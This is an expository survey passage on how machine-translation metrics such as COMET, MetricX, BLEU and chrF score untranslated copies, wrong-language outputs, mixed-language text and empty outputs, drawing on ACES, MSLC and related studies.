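ACES has two kinds of test for untranslated text. In the full-sentence test, the wrong output is an exact copy of the source, and the correct output is a translation. The sentences come from FLORES-200, XNLI and PAWS-X.

The word-level test uses real errors that Amrhein and colleagues found by reading machine translations between English and German, from French to German and from English to Marathi. These errors include source words that a system had only adapted to look like the target language. In one item, "comédiens de doublage" (voice actors) in the French source became "Doubling-Schauspielern" in the German output. The correct outputs replace this with the reference's word or a synonym.

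The table gives results from 2022, with each τ also converted into a share of correct choices. The last column is for a separate test on names and titles that a system should leave untranslated.

| Metric | Compares the output with | Untranslated text, τ | Untranslated text, percent correct | Names and titles, percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | reference | 0.781 | 89 | 98 |
| BERTScore | reference | 0.767 | 88 | 98 |
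| COMET-22 | source and reference | 0.536 | 77 | 95 |
| BLEU | reference | 0.353 | 68 | 80 |
| MS-COMET-QE-22 | source | 0.388 | 69 | 62 |
| COMETKiwi | source | 0.230 | 62 | 89 |
| COMET-QE | source | 0.135 | 57 | 56 |
| Cross-QE | source | −0.246 | 38 | 66 |
| HWTSC-Teacher-Sim | source | −0.269 | 37 | 85 |
| KG-BERTScore | source | −0.456 | 27 | 88 |
| UniTE-src | source | −0.462 | 27 | 93 |

Four of the seven reference-free metrics in the table chose the wrong output more often than the correct one. Moghe and colleagues later listed somewhat different 2022 values for two of them (−0.615 for UniTE-src and −0.094 for Cross-QE), but both are still negative.

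The scores for untranslated text average the full-sentence and word-level tests, so they can hide a near-total failure on one test. On full-sentence copies, Amrhein and colleagues found that some reference-free metrics almost always scored the copy higher than the translation, while most reference-based metrics did well or almost perfectly.

BLEU's low score probably has another cause. In the voice-actor item, the correct output has "Amateursynchronsprechern", one letter longer than the reference's "Amateursynchronsprecher". BLEU counts only whole-word matches and finds the same ones in the correct and faulty outputs, so they tie, which counts as an error. chrF gives credit for the shared characters, so it scores the correct output higher.

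### The same metric with and without a reference

The reference-free metrics in the table differ from the others in training and design as well as in their inputs, so UniTE offers a cleaner comparison. On untranslated text, it averaged −0.462 with the source alone, 0.412 with the reference alone and 0.571 with both. The difference was even larger for XLsim, a 2023 metric, which averaged 0.643 with a reference and −0.694 without one, so its share of correct choices fell from 82 to 15 percent.

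In another experiment, Moghe and colleagues tried to use UniTE to mark individual errors. For each token of an output, they found the highest cosine similarity to any token of the source, the reference or both, and used it to flag likely errors. They counted the output with fewer flagged passages as the better one. On untranslated text, this gave a τ of −0.910 with the source alone, 0.260 with the reference alone and −0.759 with both. The correct output was rated better less than 5 percent of the time with the source alone and 12 percent of the time with both. Ties lower all three τ values, since two outputs often have the same number of flagged passages.

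The most informative result is that using the reference as well as the source hardly helped. This is probably because a copied token can still match the source exactly, so it looks correct however poorly it matches the reference. A reference helps a metric penalize copies only if a poor match with the reference lowers the score.

Amrhein and colleagues explain the good results of reference-based metrics in a similar way. These metrics tend to make little use of the source and compare the output mainly with the reference. This is a fault when the reference is ambiguous, but it helps here because the correct translation is in the same language as the reference and usually shares more words with it than the copy does. The comparison works well when the source and target languages are very different, as long as the reference doesn't contain untranslated source text. When the languages are closely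 related, the copy may also share many words with the reference.

### Why some reference-free metrics reject copies

COMETKiwi and MS-COMET-QE-22 both did well on the full-sentence test in 2022, although neither uses a reference. A metric can therefore learn to reject copies when given only the source and the output.

Amrhein and colleagues suggest that the two metrics may have learned vectors that depend on the language of the text. The metrics could then detect that an output is in the same language as the source and lower its score. But they may only have learned to recognise duplicates. The full-sentence test can't distinguish these explanations, because every copy in it is exact. A better test would use an English paraphrase of an English source, which is in the wrong language but isn't a duplicate.

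The design of the network doesn't seem to determine how well a metric handles untranslated text. COMETKiwi encodes the source and output together, which could make repeated words easy to detect, but MS-COMET-QE-22 is based on COMET, which encodes them separately. Cross-QE also builds on COMET's reference-free design, yet it does badly on untranslated text.

Training data is a more plausible explanation for MS-COMET-QE-22. Its developers trained it on several times as many human ratings as COMET, covering 113 languages and 15 kinds of text. These ratings probably cover more outputs from weak systems, and so more copies with low ratings. The ACES studies did not test this by removing the copies and retraining the metric.

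A metric that rejects full copies can still miss single untranslated words. COMETKiwi and MS-COMET-QE-22 did well on full sentences but averaged only 0.230 and 0.388, respectively, over both kinds of test, so each must have scored below its average on single words. A single leftover word leaves fewer signs than a full copy because the rest of the sentence is in the right language.

COMETKiwi's success may also be fragile. In 2023, its average on untranslated text was −0.105, or 45 percent correct, which is close to random scoring. Differences in how the test was prepared in the two years may explain some of the drop. Larger versions did better that year, averaging 0.239 for XL and 0.414 for XXL. KG-BERTScore improved from −0.456 to −0.206 but still usually scored the wrong output higher.

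### How large the mistakes are

A τ value shows how often a metric chooses correctly, but not how much the two scores differ. To measure that, Moghe and colleagues divided the difference between the two scores by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half) of the metric's scores on ordinary WMT translations. A positive average means that the correct outputs scored higher.

MS-COMET-QE-22 had an average difference of 2.73 on untranslated text, so it scored the wrong outputs far below the correct ones. UniTE-src had an average difference of −0.78, so it scored the wrong outputs higher, by enough to move an output from the middle of the range to near or beyond the top quarter. Averaged over all metrics, the difference was larger for untranslated text than for any other category in ACES. Metrics that recognise untranslated text usually lower its score a lot.

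MetricX-23 chose correctly on about 74 percent of untranslated items, but its average difference was −0.02, so its wrong choices must have involved larger differences on average than its correct ones. The error rate alone doesn't show this. A developer who averages the metric's scores over a whole test set could also miss the problem, because a few copies with very high scores can cancel out many small penalties.

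The opposite happened with GEMBA-MQM, which prompts the language model GPT-4 to list the errors in a translation. It was correct on only about 55 percent of the items but had an average difference of 2.38. It probably gave equal scores to many pairs and very different scores to the rest.

### Names and titles that should stay as they are

Lowering the score whenever an output contains words from the source would also penalize correct translations, which often have to keep some of those words. ACES tests this case with 100 English-to-German items, many about songs. In one, the source mentions the song "The Toxic Waltz". The correct output keeps the title, and the wrong one translates it as "Der Toxische Walzer".

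Reference-based metrics do well here because the reference also keeps the title. chrF and BERTScore were each right on 98 of the 100 items. Reference-free metrics must identify the phrase as a title from the source alone, and their results vary much more.

Several of the reference-free metrics that failed on untranslated text did very well here. UniTE-src was right on 93 titles and KG-BERTScore on 88. In 2023, the reference-free version of XLsim was right on 97, although it scored worst that year on untranslated text. A metric that favours copied words will get both results, even if it cannot identify names. MS-COMET-QE-22 was the best reference-free metric of 2022 on untranslated text but was right on only 62 titles, so it may penalise copied words even when they are correct.

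In 2022, COMETKiwi did better than this trade-off would suggest, getting 89 titles right and scoring above chance on untranslated text. But in 2023 it got only 76 titles right. The test is also small and covers only one language pair.

A developer can catch full copies without a neural metric by checking whether the output is identical to the source. The check needs exceptions, because a line that contains only a person's name or an email address should usually stay unchanged. No such check works for single words and phrases, because it can't distinguish a song title from a word that the system failed to translate. The same concern was one reason for the language labels in MetricX-25.

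### Half-translated sentences in newer systems

RoCS-MT, Bawden and Sagot's test set, consists of English Reddit posts with spelling mistakes, abbreviations and stretched-out words. At WMT 2025, 56 systems translated it, and Bawden and Sagot scored the outputs with COMETKiwi and MetricX-24, without references. The table shows five of the English-to-Czech outputs for the sentence "politics used to be moooorrreeee poollliitte we neeeeed a return to The Discouuuurrrse".

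| System | Output | COMETKiwi (higher is better) | MetricX-24 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemTrans | ordinary Czech throughout | 54.7 | 4.6 |
| SRPOL | Czech, but with "moooorrreeee poollliitte" left in | 54.6 | 16.2 |
| ONLINE-W | the English sentence | 52.8 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Czech, with stretched-out words like those in the source | 49.6 | 14.6 |
| ctpc_nlp | the English sentence in Czech quotation marks, with a letter missing | 46.3 | 17.4 |

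COMETKiwi scored the untranslated English from ONLINE-W above GPT-4.1's Czech. It also scored SRPOL's half-translated sentence only 0.1 points below GemTrans's complete translation. MetricX-24 gave both English outputs worse scores than GPT-4.1's translation, and its scores for SRPOL and GemTrans were 11.6 points apart on its 25-point scale.

A single sentence can't show how often this happens, and the stretched-out words in this one are unusual and probably make the scores unreliable for every output. The two English outputs are nearly identical, but their COMETKiwi scores differ by 6.5 points, about twice the gap between ONLINE-W and GPT-4.1. MetricX-24 also scored GPT-4.1's Czech far below GemTrans's, although GPT-4.1 reproduced the style of the post and GemTrans did not. Still, the example shows that COMETKiwi can score a full copy higher than a translation by a strong system, despite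 its good results on the full-sentence test in 2022.

*XQ-MEval* (2026) contains enough partial copies to measure the problem in nine languages. The dataset starts from 102 English sentences in FLORES and their professional translations into Chinese, Japanese, Lao, Vietnamese, Indonesian, French, Spanish, Sinhala and German. The language model GPT-4o replaced a word or phrase in each translation with the original English. It did this separately for the first and second half of each sentence, which gave up to 204 errors per language. It also made versions with additions, omissions and mistranslations.

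Native speakers then checked the results, with two reviewers for six languages and one each for Lao, Vietnamese and Sinhala. They rejected an untranslated phrase if it was the name of a person or place, such as "Artibonite River" in a Chinese sentence. This removed many cases in which copying is acceptable. Between 171 and 188 untranslated errors remained per language, for a total of 1,623.

The published results combine all four error types, so they don't show how well any metric detects leftover English. The developers leave the comparison of error types to future work. That comparison would also be too easy for reference-based metrics, because the error-free translation in this dataset is the reference itself. It would be more useful for reference-free metrics, which can detect the leftover phrase only by comparing the translation with the source.

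In the combined results, the same number of errors led to very different scores in different languages. With one major error per sentence, XCOMET-XL's average score was 91 out of 100 in German but 64 in Lao. A developer who sets a single minimum score to filter out half-translated sentences would therefore let many through in German while rejecting better translations in Lao.

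## Accurate translations into a closely related language

Multilingual translation systems sometimes produce a good translation into the wrong language, often one similar to the language requested. Someone who asks for Spanish may get Catalan. Most learned metrics handle this error worse than BLEU and chrF, although part of the gap comes from the way ACES tests for it.

### Machine Spanish against human Catalan

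Amrhein and colleagues made the 2,000 wrong-language items in ACES from FLORES-200. When the requested language is Spanish, the wrong output is the human Catalan version of the sentence. The reference is the human Spanish version, and the correct output is a machine translation into Spanish.

The items cover three pairs of similar languages: Hindi and Marathi, Spanish and Catalan, and Czech and Polish. By ACES's classification, the first language in each pair has more training text. In half of the items, the requested language is the first of the pair and the wrong output is in the second. The other half reverses these roles. The source is in English, or in French when the requested language is Marathi.

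In one item, the English source is "Cell comes from the Latin word cella which means small room." The other three texts are:

- **Reference (Spanish, human):** "El término célula deriva de la palabra latina cella, que quiere decir «cuarto pequeño»."
- **Correct output (Spanish, machine):** "La célula viene de la palabra latina cella que significa habitación pequeña."
- **Wrong output (Catalan, human):** "Cèl·lula ve de la paraula llatina cella, que vol dir habitació petita."

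Each output has 12 words, not counting punctuation. The Spanish one shares 7 of them with the reference, including the six-word run "de la palabra latina cella que". The Catalan one shares only "de", "la", "cella" and "que". The Spanish output also shares 5 of its 11 two-word runs with the reference, while the Catalan output shares 2 of 11. BLEU therefore scores the Spanish output higher.

However, a bilingual reader who judged only the meaning could reasonably prefer the Catalan. It has no article before "cèl·lula", so the sentence is clearly about the word, as in English. The Spanish output starts with "La célula" ("the cell"), which suggests that the cell itself comes from a Latin word.

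### Surface metrics do better than learned ones

The table gives results from 2022, with each τ also converted into a share of correct choices.

| Metric | Compares the output with | τ | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | reference | 0.691 | 85 |
| BLEU | reference | 0.661 | 83 |
| BERTScore | reference | 0.563 | 78 |
| BLEURT-20 | reference | 0.533 | 77 |
| COMET-20 | source and reference | 0.033 | 52 |
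| COMET-22 | source and reference | −0.318 | 34 |
| UniTE | source and reference | −0.337 | 33 |
| UniTE-ref | reference | −0.387 | 31 |
| KG-BERTScore | source | 0.306 | 65 |
| COMETKiwi | source | −0.359 | 32 |
| COMET-QE | source | −0.505 | 25 |

BLEU had the lowest ACES-Score of the 24 metrics that year but the second-highest result on these items. COMET-22 and COMETKiwi, which did much better overall, scored the wrong output higher on about two-thirds of the items. With 2,000 items, chance alone would rarely move a result more than about two percentage points from 50%, so these errors are systematic.

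chrF and BLEU don't recognise Spanish, but two Spanish sentences usually share more characters and words than a Spanish and a Catalan one. The reliance on shared wording that hurts these metrics on paraphrases helps them here.

The newer metrics from 2023 did no better. Amrhein and colleagues report scores of −0.423 for XCOMET-Ensemble, −0.486 for MetricX-23 and −0.702 for its reference-free version, MetricX-23-QE. MetricX-23-QE was right on only 15 percent of the items, while the random baseline scored −0.113 and was right on 44 percent.

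The mistakes can also be large. Moghe and colleagues found that the average score difference for MetricX-23-QE was −1.163, meaning that the output in the wrong language scored higher by more than the interquartile range of the metric's scores on ordinary translations. COMET-20 ranked the two outputs correctly slightly more than half the time, but its average difference was −0.322.

### What a language-neutral encoder does

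The multilingual encoders that let these metrics compare an English source with a Spanish output also make Catalan look much like Spanish.

Suppose that a sentence vector has one part for meaning and another for language, so that the distance between two sentences is

distance = √(difference in meaning² + difference in language²)

The Spanish machine translation contains a few errors, so it differs from the reference by 0.3 in meaning and 0 in language. The Catalan human translation differs by 0.1 in meaning. If the language difference is 0.5, the Catalan is 0.51 away from the reference, and the Spanish is closer. If the encoder's training has reduced the language difference to 0.2, the Catalan is 0.22 away, and it is closer than the Spanish. The less the encoder distinguishes the languages, the smaller the error in the Spanish needed to rank it below the Catalan.

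Amrhein and colleagues suggest much the same explanation. They point out that similar languages share many strings, such as names spelled the same in Hindi and Marathi, so the reference has some overlap with both outputs. Which output scores higher may then depend on meaning, some of which the machine translation may have lost. They left this for future work, and Moghe and colleagues repeat the explanation without testing it.

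Training on human ratings does little to restore a metric's ability to tell languages apart, because the ratings cover so few wrong-language outputs. A good translation is always in a different language from its source, so the metric must also learn to ignore that difference.

A multilingual encoder alone doesn't cause the failure. BERTScore uses multilingual BERT for Spanish, Hindi and the other target languages here, and it chose correctly 78 percent of the time. It compares individual tokens, so it can benefit from words the output and the reference share.

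Moghe and colleagues found similar evidence when they used UniTE's token vectors to flag likely errors. With only the reference, the flagged passages gave a τ of 0.387, while UniTE's ordinary score had a τ of −0.387. With both the source and the reference, the values were 0.484 and −0.337. The token vectors therefore still contain information that favours the Spanish output, but UniTE's final score reflects it poorly. That information could be about shared wording rather than the language itself.

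Metrics trained on human ratings don't always fail. BLEURT-20, a learned metric that compares the output with the reference, was right on 77 percent of the items. Its developers first trained it on the scores of other automatic metrics and on similarity scores for damaged sentences, and then on human ratings. The first stage may have trained it to reward shared wording, but ACES can't show whether this explains the result.

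### What changed when MetricX learned from MQM ratings

Google entered four versions of MetricX in 2022, in two sizes. One version of each size was trained on DA ratings collected between 2015 and 2019, and the other on a mixture of those ratings and MQM ratings from 2020. The last column of the table gives results on the ACES group that includes wrong names, numbers and units.

| Size | Ratings | Wrong language, τ | Percent correct | Average score difference | Names, numbers and units, τ |
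|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL | DA | 0.521 | 76 | 0.752 | 0.493 |
| XL | DA and MQM | −0.126 | 44 | −0.560 | 0.677 |
| XXL | DA | 0.250 | 63 | 0.088 | 0.541 |
| XXL | DA and MQM | −0.321 | 34 | −0.768 | 0.713 |

Adding MQM ratings lowered τ on the wrong-language items by 0.647 in the XL model and by 0.571 in the larger XXL model. Both models got better at detecting wrong names, wrong numbers and words that were too general. For the overly general words, τ rose from 0.376 to 0.602 in XL and from 0.246 to 0.552 in XXL.

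One explanation is that training on MQM ratings made the models more sensitive to small errors in meaning. Such a model would find more errors in the Spanish machine translation than in the Catalan human one. Unless it also learned to penalise the wrong language, this sensitivity would make it do worse on these items.

But the models got worse on additions, a kind of meaning error in which the output contains invented content. τ fell from 0.395 to −0.281 in the XL model and from 0.303 to −0.099 in the XXL model. The models may also have lost some of what they had learned about languages without MQM ratings, as MetricX-24 later did in its second stage of training. Most MQM annotators had rated translations into German or English, and neither is among the six target languages in the wrong-language items.

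The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the type of rating, the mix of languages, the year and the amount of data all changed together. It also doesn't show that DA ratings contain examples of wrong-language outputs with low scores. A clearer test would keep the languages and sentences the same and change only the type of rating, or add and remove wrong-language examples.

Model size also matters. The XXL models scored 0.271 and 0.195 below the XL models with the same ratings. In 2023, COMETKiwi scored −0.380 in its XL version and −0.537 in its XXL version, while XCOMET scored −0.367 and −0.507. A larger encoder may be better at spotting translation errors, more neutral between languages, or both.

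COMET-22 may be another example of the effect of ratings. The 2022 version combined a model trained on DA ratings with one trained on DA and MQM ratings, and it scored −0.318. In 2023, COMET-22's listed score was 0.078. Changes in data preparation affected only 160 of the 2,000 wrong-language items, which could have changed τ by at most 0.16. The organisers therefore probably ran a different version, perhaps the DA-trained model alone, which Unbabel had released separately. This would fit the pattern in MetricX, but the ACES papers describe COMET-22 the same way in both years.

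More data has helped in at least one case. Cometoid22 is a reference-free metric trained to reproduce COMET-22's scores, and its developers entered three versions, each trained on data up to a later year. Their τ values were −0.454, −0.472 and −0.319. The last version was still wrong about two times in three, and Amrhein and colleagues say that explaining the gain would require a closer look at the training data.

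### A task with no right answer

For metrics without a reference, the task has a more basic problem. Such a metric computes a score f(source, output). Suppose that x is an English sentence, s is a perfect Spanish translation and c is a perfect Catalan one. A user who wants Spanish needs

f(x, s) > f(x, c)

and a user who wants Catalan needs

f(x, c) > f(x, s)

A metric can't satisfy users who want different languages if the requested language isn't part of its input. If half the users want each language, such a metric will be right at most half the time. Amrhein and colleagues similarly say that comparing two human translations would be unsolvable for reference-free metrics that have no way to specify the language.

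A sensible metric would give both translations the same score, but ACES would count every such tie as an error, which makes some language model results hard to interpret. The older OpenAI model that Moghe and colleagues tested scored 0.026 with a reference and −0.688 without one, but many of its errors may have been ties.

ACES compares a machine translation with a human one. A reference-free metric could pass in both directions by scoring machine-translated Spanish above human-translated Catalan and machine-translated Catalan above human-translated Spanish, but only if it generally scored machine translations higher. A metric that detects translation errors well will tend to score the human translation higher, so Amrhein and colleagues expected reference-free metrics to do this.

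The 2023 results fit this account. Of all the metrics that year, the variant MetricX-23-QE-c had the highest average τ on mistranslations (0.721) and the lowest on wrong-language items (−0.712). Its low score on wrong-language items is hardly evidence that it measures translation quality poorly.

KG-BERTScore's 65 percent in 2022 isn't evidence that it took the requested language into account either. It measured how closely the output matched the source, and machine translations often follow the source's wording more closely than human ones do. In 2023, its developers replaced that similarity measure with a learned reference-free metric. Its τ fell from 0.306 to −0.307, while its average on mistranslations rose from 0.489 to 0.585.

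### What the items measure when there is a reference

This error is harder to justify in reference-based metrics, because the reference shows which language was requested. When COMET-22 or UniTE scores the Catalan translation higher, it is failing to use that information.

The machine translation in the correct language may contain errors, so each item also tests whether a metric penalizes the wrong language more than it penalizes those errors. A metric that deducts 3 points for Catalan and 5 points for the errors in the Spanish fails the item, even though it penalizes the wrong language. A low τ therefore means that the penalty for the wrong language is usually smaller than the penalty for the translation errors, but not necessarily zero.

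Which translation is better can depend on how serious those errors are. A Spanish speaker might prefer the Catalan to a badly garbled Spanish sentence. But if the Spanish only has a slightly awkward article, as in the "cell" example, someone publishing a Spanish website would probably want the Spanish. The test treats both cases the same way, and ACES items don't come with human ratings of the machine translations.

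A cleaner test would compare a human Spanish translation with a human Catalan one, using a second human Spanish translation as the reference. If a metric still scored the Catalan higher, machine translation errors could not be the reason. Tests with unrelated languages would also show whether the failure depends on the similarity between Spanish and Catalan. Neither change would help with reference-free metrics unless the input also named the requested language.

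### Asking for the larger or the smaller language

Testing both directions prevents a metric from doing well simply because it favours one language. A metric that always scored Spanish above Catalan would be right whenever the requested language was Spanish and wrong whenever it was Catalan, so its average τ would be 0.

Metrics should do better when the requested language has more training text than the wrong one, for two reasons. If Spanish is requested and the wrong output is in Catalan, the correct output should contain fewer errors, because machine translation is usually better into Spanish. The encoder has also seen less Catalan, so it may represent the wrong output less accurately. When Catalan is requested instead, both factors could lower the correct output's score. This reasoning is less convincing for Czech and Polish, since both have plenty of text.

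The main ACES results average the two directions, which have 1,000 items each. Because τ cannot be below −1, the average still sets an upper limit on τ in each direction. MetricX-23-QE's average of −0.702 means that its τ was at most −0.404 in each direction, so it was right on at most 30 percent of the items in either one. COMET-QE's average of −0.505 means that it did no better than chance in either direction. COMET-22's average of −0.318 is less informative, because it could have been right on up to 68 percent of the items in one direction while failing badly in the other.

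Amrhein and colleagues report that, when the requested language is Hindi, Spanish or Czech, metrics trained on WMT ratings did better on language pairs that were not in those ratings than on pairs that were. Unfamiliarity with a language pair therefore doesn't fully explain the failure. But the comparison involves only three pairs, which also differ in how similar the two languages are and in how good the machine translations are.

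## Unrelated languages, mixed languages and empty outputs

The Spanish and Catalan items in ACES compare a machine translation with a human one, so a metric can fail them because it penalises translation errors heavily. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2024), in *MSLC24*, avoided this problem by using only human translations, and chose two languages that look much less alike, German and Spanish. MSLC24 is the second edition of the Metric Score Landscape Challenge, a series from Canada's National Research Council that tests metrics on outputs that are worse or stranger than those of the strong systems at WMT.

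### German, Spanish and a mixture

The test has ten English news texts, each a sentence or a paragraph, to be translated into German. WMT had two human German translations of each text. The first is used as the reference and the second as the correct output. The first wrong output is a human Spanish translation. The second wrong output is a mixture that Knowles and colleagues made by hand, replacing parts of the Spanish with parts of the second German translation. Someone who reads both languages can still follow the mixture.

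One text ends with the sentence "Now the World Bank wants to rapidly accelerate that time frame." The test has four other versions of this sentence:

- **Reference (German):** "Die Weltbank hat sich nun zum Ziel gesetzt, diesen Zeitraum deutlich zu verkürzen."
- **Correct output (German):** "Jetzt möchte die Weltbank diesen Zeitrahmen erheblich verkürzen."
- **Mixture:** "Jetzt möchte die Weltbank acelerar ese plazo rápidamente."
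- **Wrong language (Spanish):** "Ahora, el Banco Mundial quiere acelerar ese plazo rápidamente."

Knowles and colleagues expected a good metric to score the German highest, the mixture lower and the Spanish lowest. Counting the words each output shares with the reference gives the same order. For this sentence, the German output shares four of its eight words, the mixture two of eight, and the Spanish none.

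The table shows how many times out of ten each metric agreed with each part of this order. Ties count as agreement here, but ACES counts them as errors.

| Metric | Uses a reference? | German at or above mixture | German at or above Spanish | Mixture at or above Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | yes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| chrF | yes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| BERTScore | yes | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 10 | 10 | 3 |
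| MetricX-24-Hybrid | yes | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| XCOMET | yes | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| PrismRefMedium | yes | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| GEMBA-ESA | no | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-QE | no | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| XCOMET-QE | no | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| CometKiwi | no | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| XLsimMqm | no | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Twelve of the 15 reference-based metrics in the full results scored the German at least as high as the Spanish every time. They include COMET-22, although it chose the wrong language on about two-thirds of the ACES items in 2022. The German output has no machine translation errors that could cancel out a penalty for Spanish, and German is easier to tell from Spanish than Catalan is. MSLC24 differs from ACES in both ways, so it can't show which matters more.

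CometKiwi scored the German at or above the Spanish only four times and XCOMET-QE six times, which is about what chance would produce. Neither metric takes the user's desired language as input. *In the Blind* (2026) describes the same weakness in selecting among translations by 26 systems.

MetricX-24-Hybrid-QE doesn't receive the requested language as input either, yet it scored the German translation higher all ten times. It would have given the same scores if the user had wanted Spanish, so its perfect result reflects a bias toward these German translations. This may be because its MQM training data covers English to German but not English to Spanish. XLsimMqm, a version of XLsim, scored the Spanish higher nine times out of ten.

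GEMBA-ESA prompts a large language model for a score, and the prompt names the target language. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) explains that the language is named because reference-free metrics are prone to "being fooled by fluent output in the wrong language". A metric with such a prompt could in principle score translations correctly whichever language the user wants.

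### Should a mixture beat clean Spanish?

A person who reads only German can tell from the mixed-language output that the World Bank now wants something, but learns almost nothing from the all-Spanish one. A person who reads both languages would probably prefer the all-Spanish output. An editor who needs a German text would have to retranslate most of either one.

Error-marking schemes don't settle whether the mixture is better than the fully Spanish translation. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) adapts MQM and counts words from an unintended language as an accuracy error. This seems to favour the mixture, which has fewer Spanish words. However, an annotator might mark the whole Spanish translation as one long error and each Spanish passage in the mixture as a separate one, and then the mixture could get the larger penalty.

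In 2024, Knowles and colleagues expected the mixture to score higher than a sentence with no German, but a year later they called the right order an open question that depends on the audience. The last column of the table is therefore best read as describing what each metric responds to. BLEU and chrF scores rise with the number of German words that the mixture shares with the reference. COMET-22, XCOMET and MetricX usually score the mixture lower, which suggests that they penalize a sentence more for changing language halfway than for containing no German.

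The reverse test gives some support for this reading. When the requested language was Spanish and the wrong output was German, both versions of MetricX-24-Hybrid again scored the mixture below the clean text all ten times. XCOMET did so nine times and COMET-22 six times. But PrismRefMedium, which had never scored the mixture at or above the Spanish, scored it at or above the German nine times. Results for one language pair therefore don't hold for every metric in another.

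With only ten items, luck can also affect the results a lot. A metric that is right only 70 percent of the time would get all ten right about once in 35 attempts. Ten tosses of a fair coin give four, five or six heads about two-thirds of the time, so chance could easily explain the gap between CometKiwi's four and XCOMET-QE's six. Chance could also explain COMET-22's three mixtures, but it is a much less likely explanation for XCOMET's one. Knowles and colleagues present these small tests as a way to find out whether larger ones are worthwhile.

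### How much COMET deducts for the wrong language

Zouhar and colleagues used far more text and measured how much COMET-22's average score falls when the language is wrong. They took translations of the same English texts into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese by Online-A, an online system in WMT's 2023 competition. They swapped the outputs between languages, so that COMET-22 compared, for example, a Russian translation with a Ukrainian reference. For comparison, they scored empty outputs and random human-written sentences in the requested language.

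| What COMET-22 scored | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested | Chinese requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into the requested language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Translation into Russian | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Translation into Ukrainian | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Random sentences in the requested language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Nothing | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

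The requested language has the highest average in every column, which is consistent with COMET-22's ten out of ten on German and Spanish. But the deduction for a similar language is small. The average score falls by 0.025 when Russian replaces Ukrainian and by 0.056 when Ukrainian replaces Russian. If Online-A translates better into Russian, that would shrink the first difference and enlarge the second by the same amount, so their average, about 0.04, is a better estimate of the penalty for the language itself. A few translation errors could easily lower the score by more than that, which would explain why COMET-22 can penalise the wrong language and still fail most of the ACES items.

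Distance between the languages can't be the whole explanation. Output in Chinese instead of Russian lowers the score by 0.317, but output in Russian instead of Chinese lowers it by only 0.207, though the distance is the same.

Zouhar and colleagues find it worrying that text in a completely wrong language scores well above random sentences in the right one. This ranking is defensible when a Ukrainian reader receives Russian, because many Ukrainian readers can understand an accurate Russian translation, while a random Ukrainian sentence is useless. It is harder to defend when a Russian speaker receives Chinese, although a random Russian sentence could also mislead that person.

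The more practical problem is that these errors barely change a system's average score. If one in ten outputs that should be in Ukrainian is in Russian, the average falls at these scores from 0.832 to about 0.830, which a developer would probably ignore. If those outputs were in Chinese, it would fall to about 0.803. The Russian case is realistic. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that the translation model TowerInstruct tended to answer in other languages when asked to translate from Czech into Ukrainian, and warns that COMET may still score Russian output highly there.

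### When the system returns nothing

BLEU and chrF give an empty output a score of zero because it shares no text with the reference. Learned metrics are not guaranteed to do the same unless their developers add a rule for it.

In WMT's 2023 competition, one system returned nothing for 14 Hebrew-to-English segments. *Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC23)* (Lo, Larkin and Knowles, 2023) found that metrics disagreed about these empty outputs. Of two metrics that mark errors, GEMBA-MQM gave them its worst possible score, −25, and MaTESe gave them its best, 0. COMET gave them an average of 0.796, compared with a range of 0.287 to 0.995 for its scores on the same news data. But each source and reference was just a full stop, so these outputs are poor evidence of how a metric treats a missing sentence.

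MSLC24 paired an empty output with ordinary sentences, phrases, words and punctuation marks. COMET-22 sensibly gave lower scores as the missing text got longer, and scored missing sentences near the bottom of its range. MetricX-24-Hybrid and XCOMET gave empty outputs middling to high scores. GEMBA-ESA usually gave them its lowest score but occasionally its highest.

Knowles and colleagues also tested the opposite error, in which a system produces text from an empty source. When the reference was also empty, MetricX-24-Hybrid scored some punctuation marks, words and phrases higher than every real translation in WMT's news test.

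Raw COMET scores make the problem look larger than it is, because COMET-22 rarely gives scores near zero. Even random sentences with their words shuffled averaged between 0.244 and 0.419. Zouhar and colleagues found that COMET-22 gave empty outputs an average of 0.316 to 0.392, depending on the language pair. *Anti-LM Decoding for Zero-shot In-context Machine Translation* (2023) likewise reports that a model can score 34 out of 100 for producing nothing and 70 for repeating the source.

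Scoring an empty output above a real translation is a more serious failure. Across eight language directions, COMET-22 scored 21 of Online-A's 12,861 translations below an empty line, and CometKiwi scored 25 below it, about 0.2 percent in each case. For CometKiwi from German to English, however, it was 8 of 550, or 1.5 percent. CometKiwi also gave empty outputs a higher average score than random but fluent English sentences, by 0.537 to 0.447 with German sources and 0.467 to 0.391 with Chinese ones. An unrelated sentence may well be worse than no translation, but both metrics' scores for an empty line also varied with the source text, even though an empty translation is equally useless for any full sentence.

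### What the training data lacks

Zouhar and colleagues suggest that COMET handles empty outputs badly because it probably never saw any with a rating of zero in training. The human ratings it was trained on cover what real systems produced for WMT, and such systems rarely return nothing. Training therefore never lowers the score of an empty output, which depends instead on what the network learned from other inputs. The same reasoning applies to fluent text in the wrong language.

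Juraska and colleagues tested this explanation for empty outputs while developing MetricX-24. They made artificial training examples of several kinds of bad translation, including empty ones, which they gave the worst score, 25. The table shows the percentage of cases in which four versions of the reference-based metric ranked a real translation above an artificial bad one. The last two columns are for fluent sentences unrelated to the source and for sentences without their final punctuation mark.

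| Ratings in the second training stage | Artificial examples? | Empty | Unrelated | Missing punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM | no | 51 | 81 | 84 |
| MQM and DA | no | 54 | 92 | 86 |
| MQM | yes | 94 | 99 | 85 |
| MQM and DA | yes | 97 | 99 | 82 |

The metric correctly ranked an empty translation as the worse one 54 percent of the time without the artificial examples and 97 percent of the time with them. For each kind of error, Juraska and colleagues added only one example per 100 ordinary ones in the first stage and one per 5,000 in the second. They trained each version only once, but the improvement is too large to put down to chance variation between training runs.

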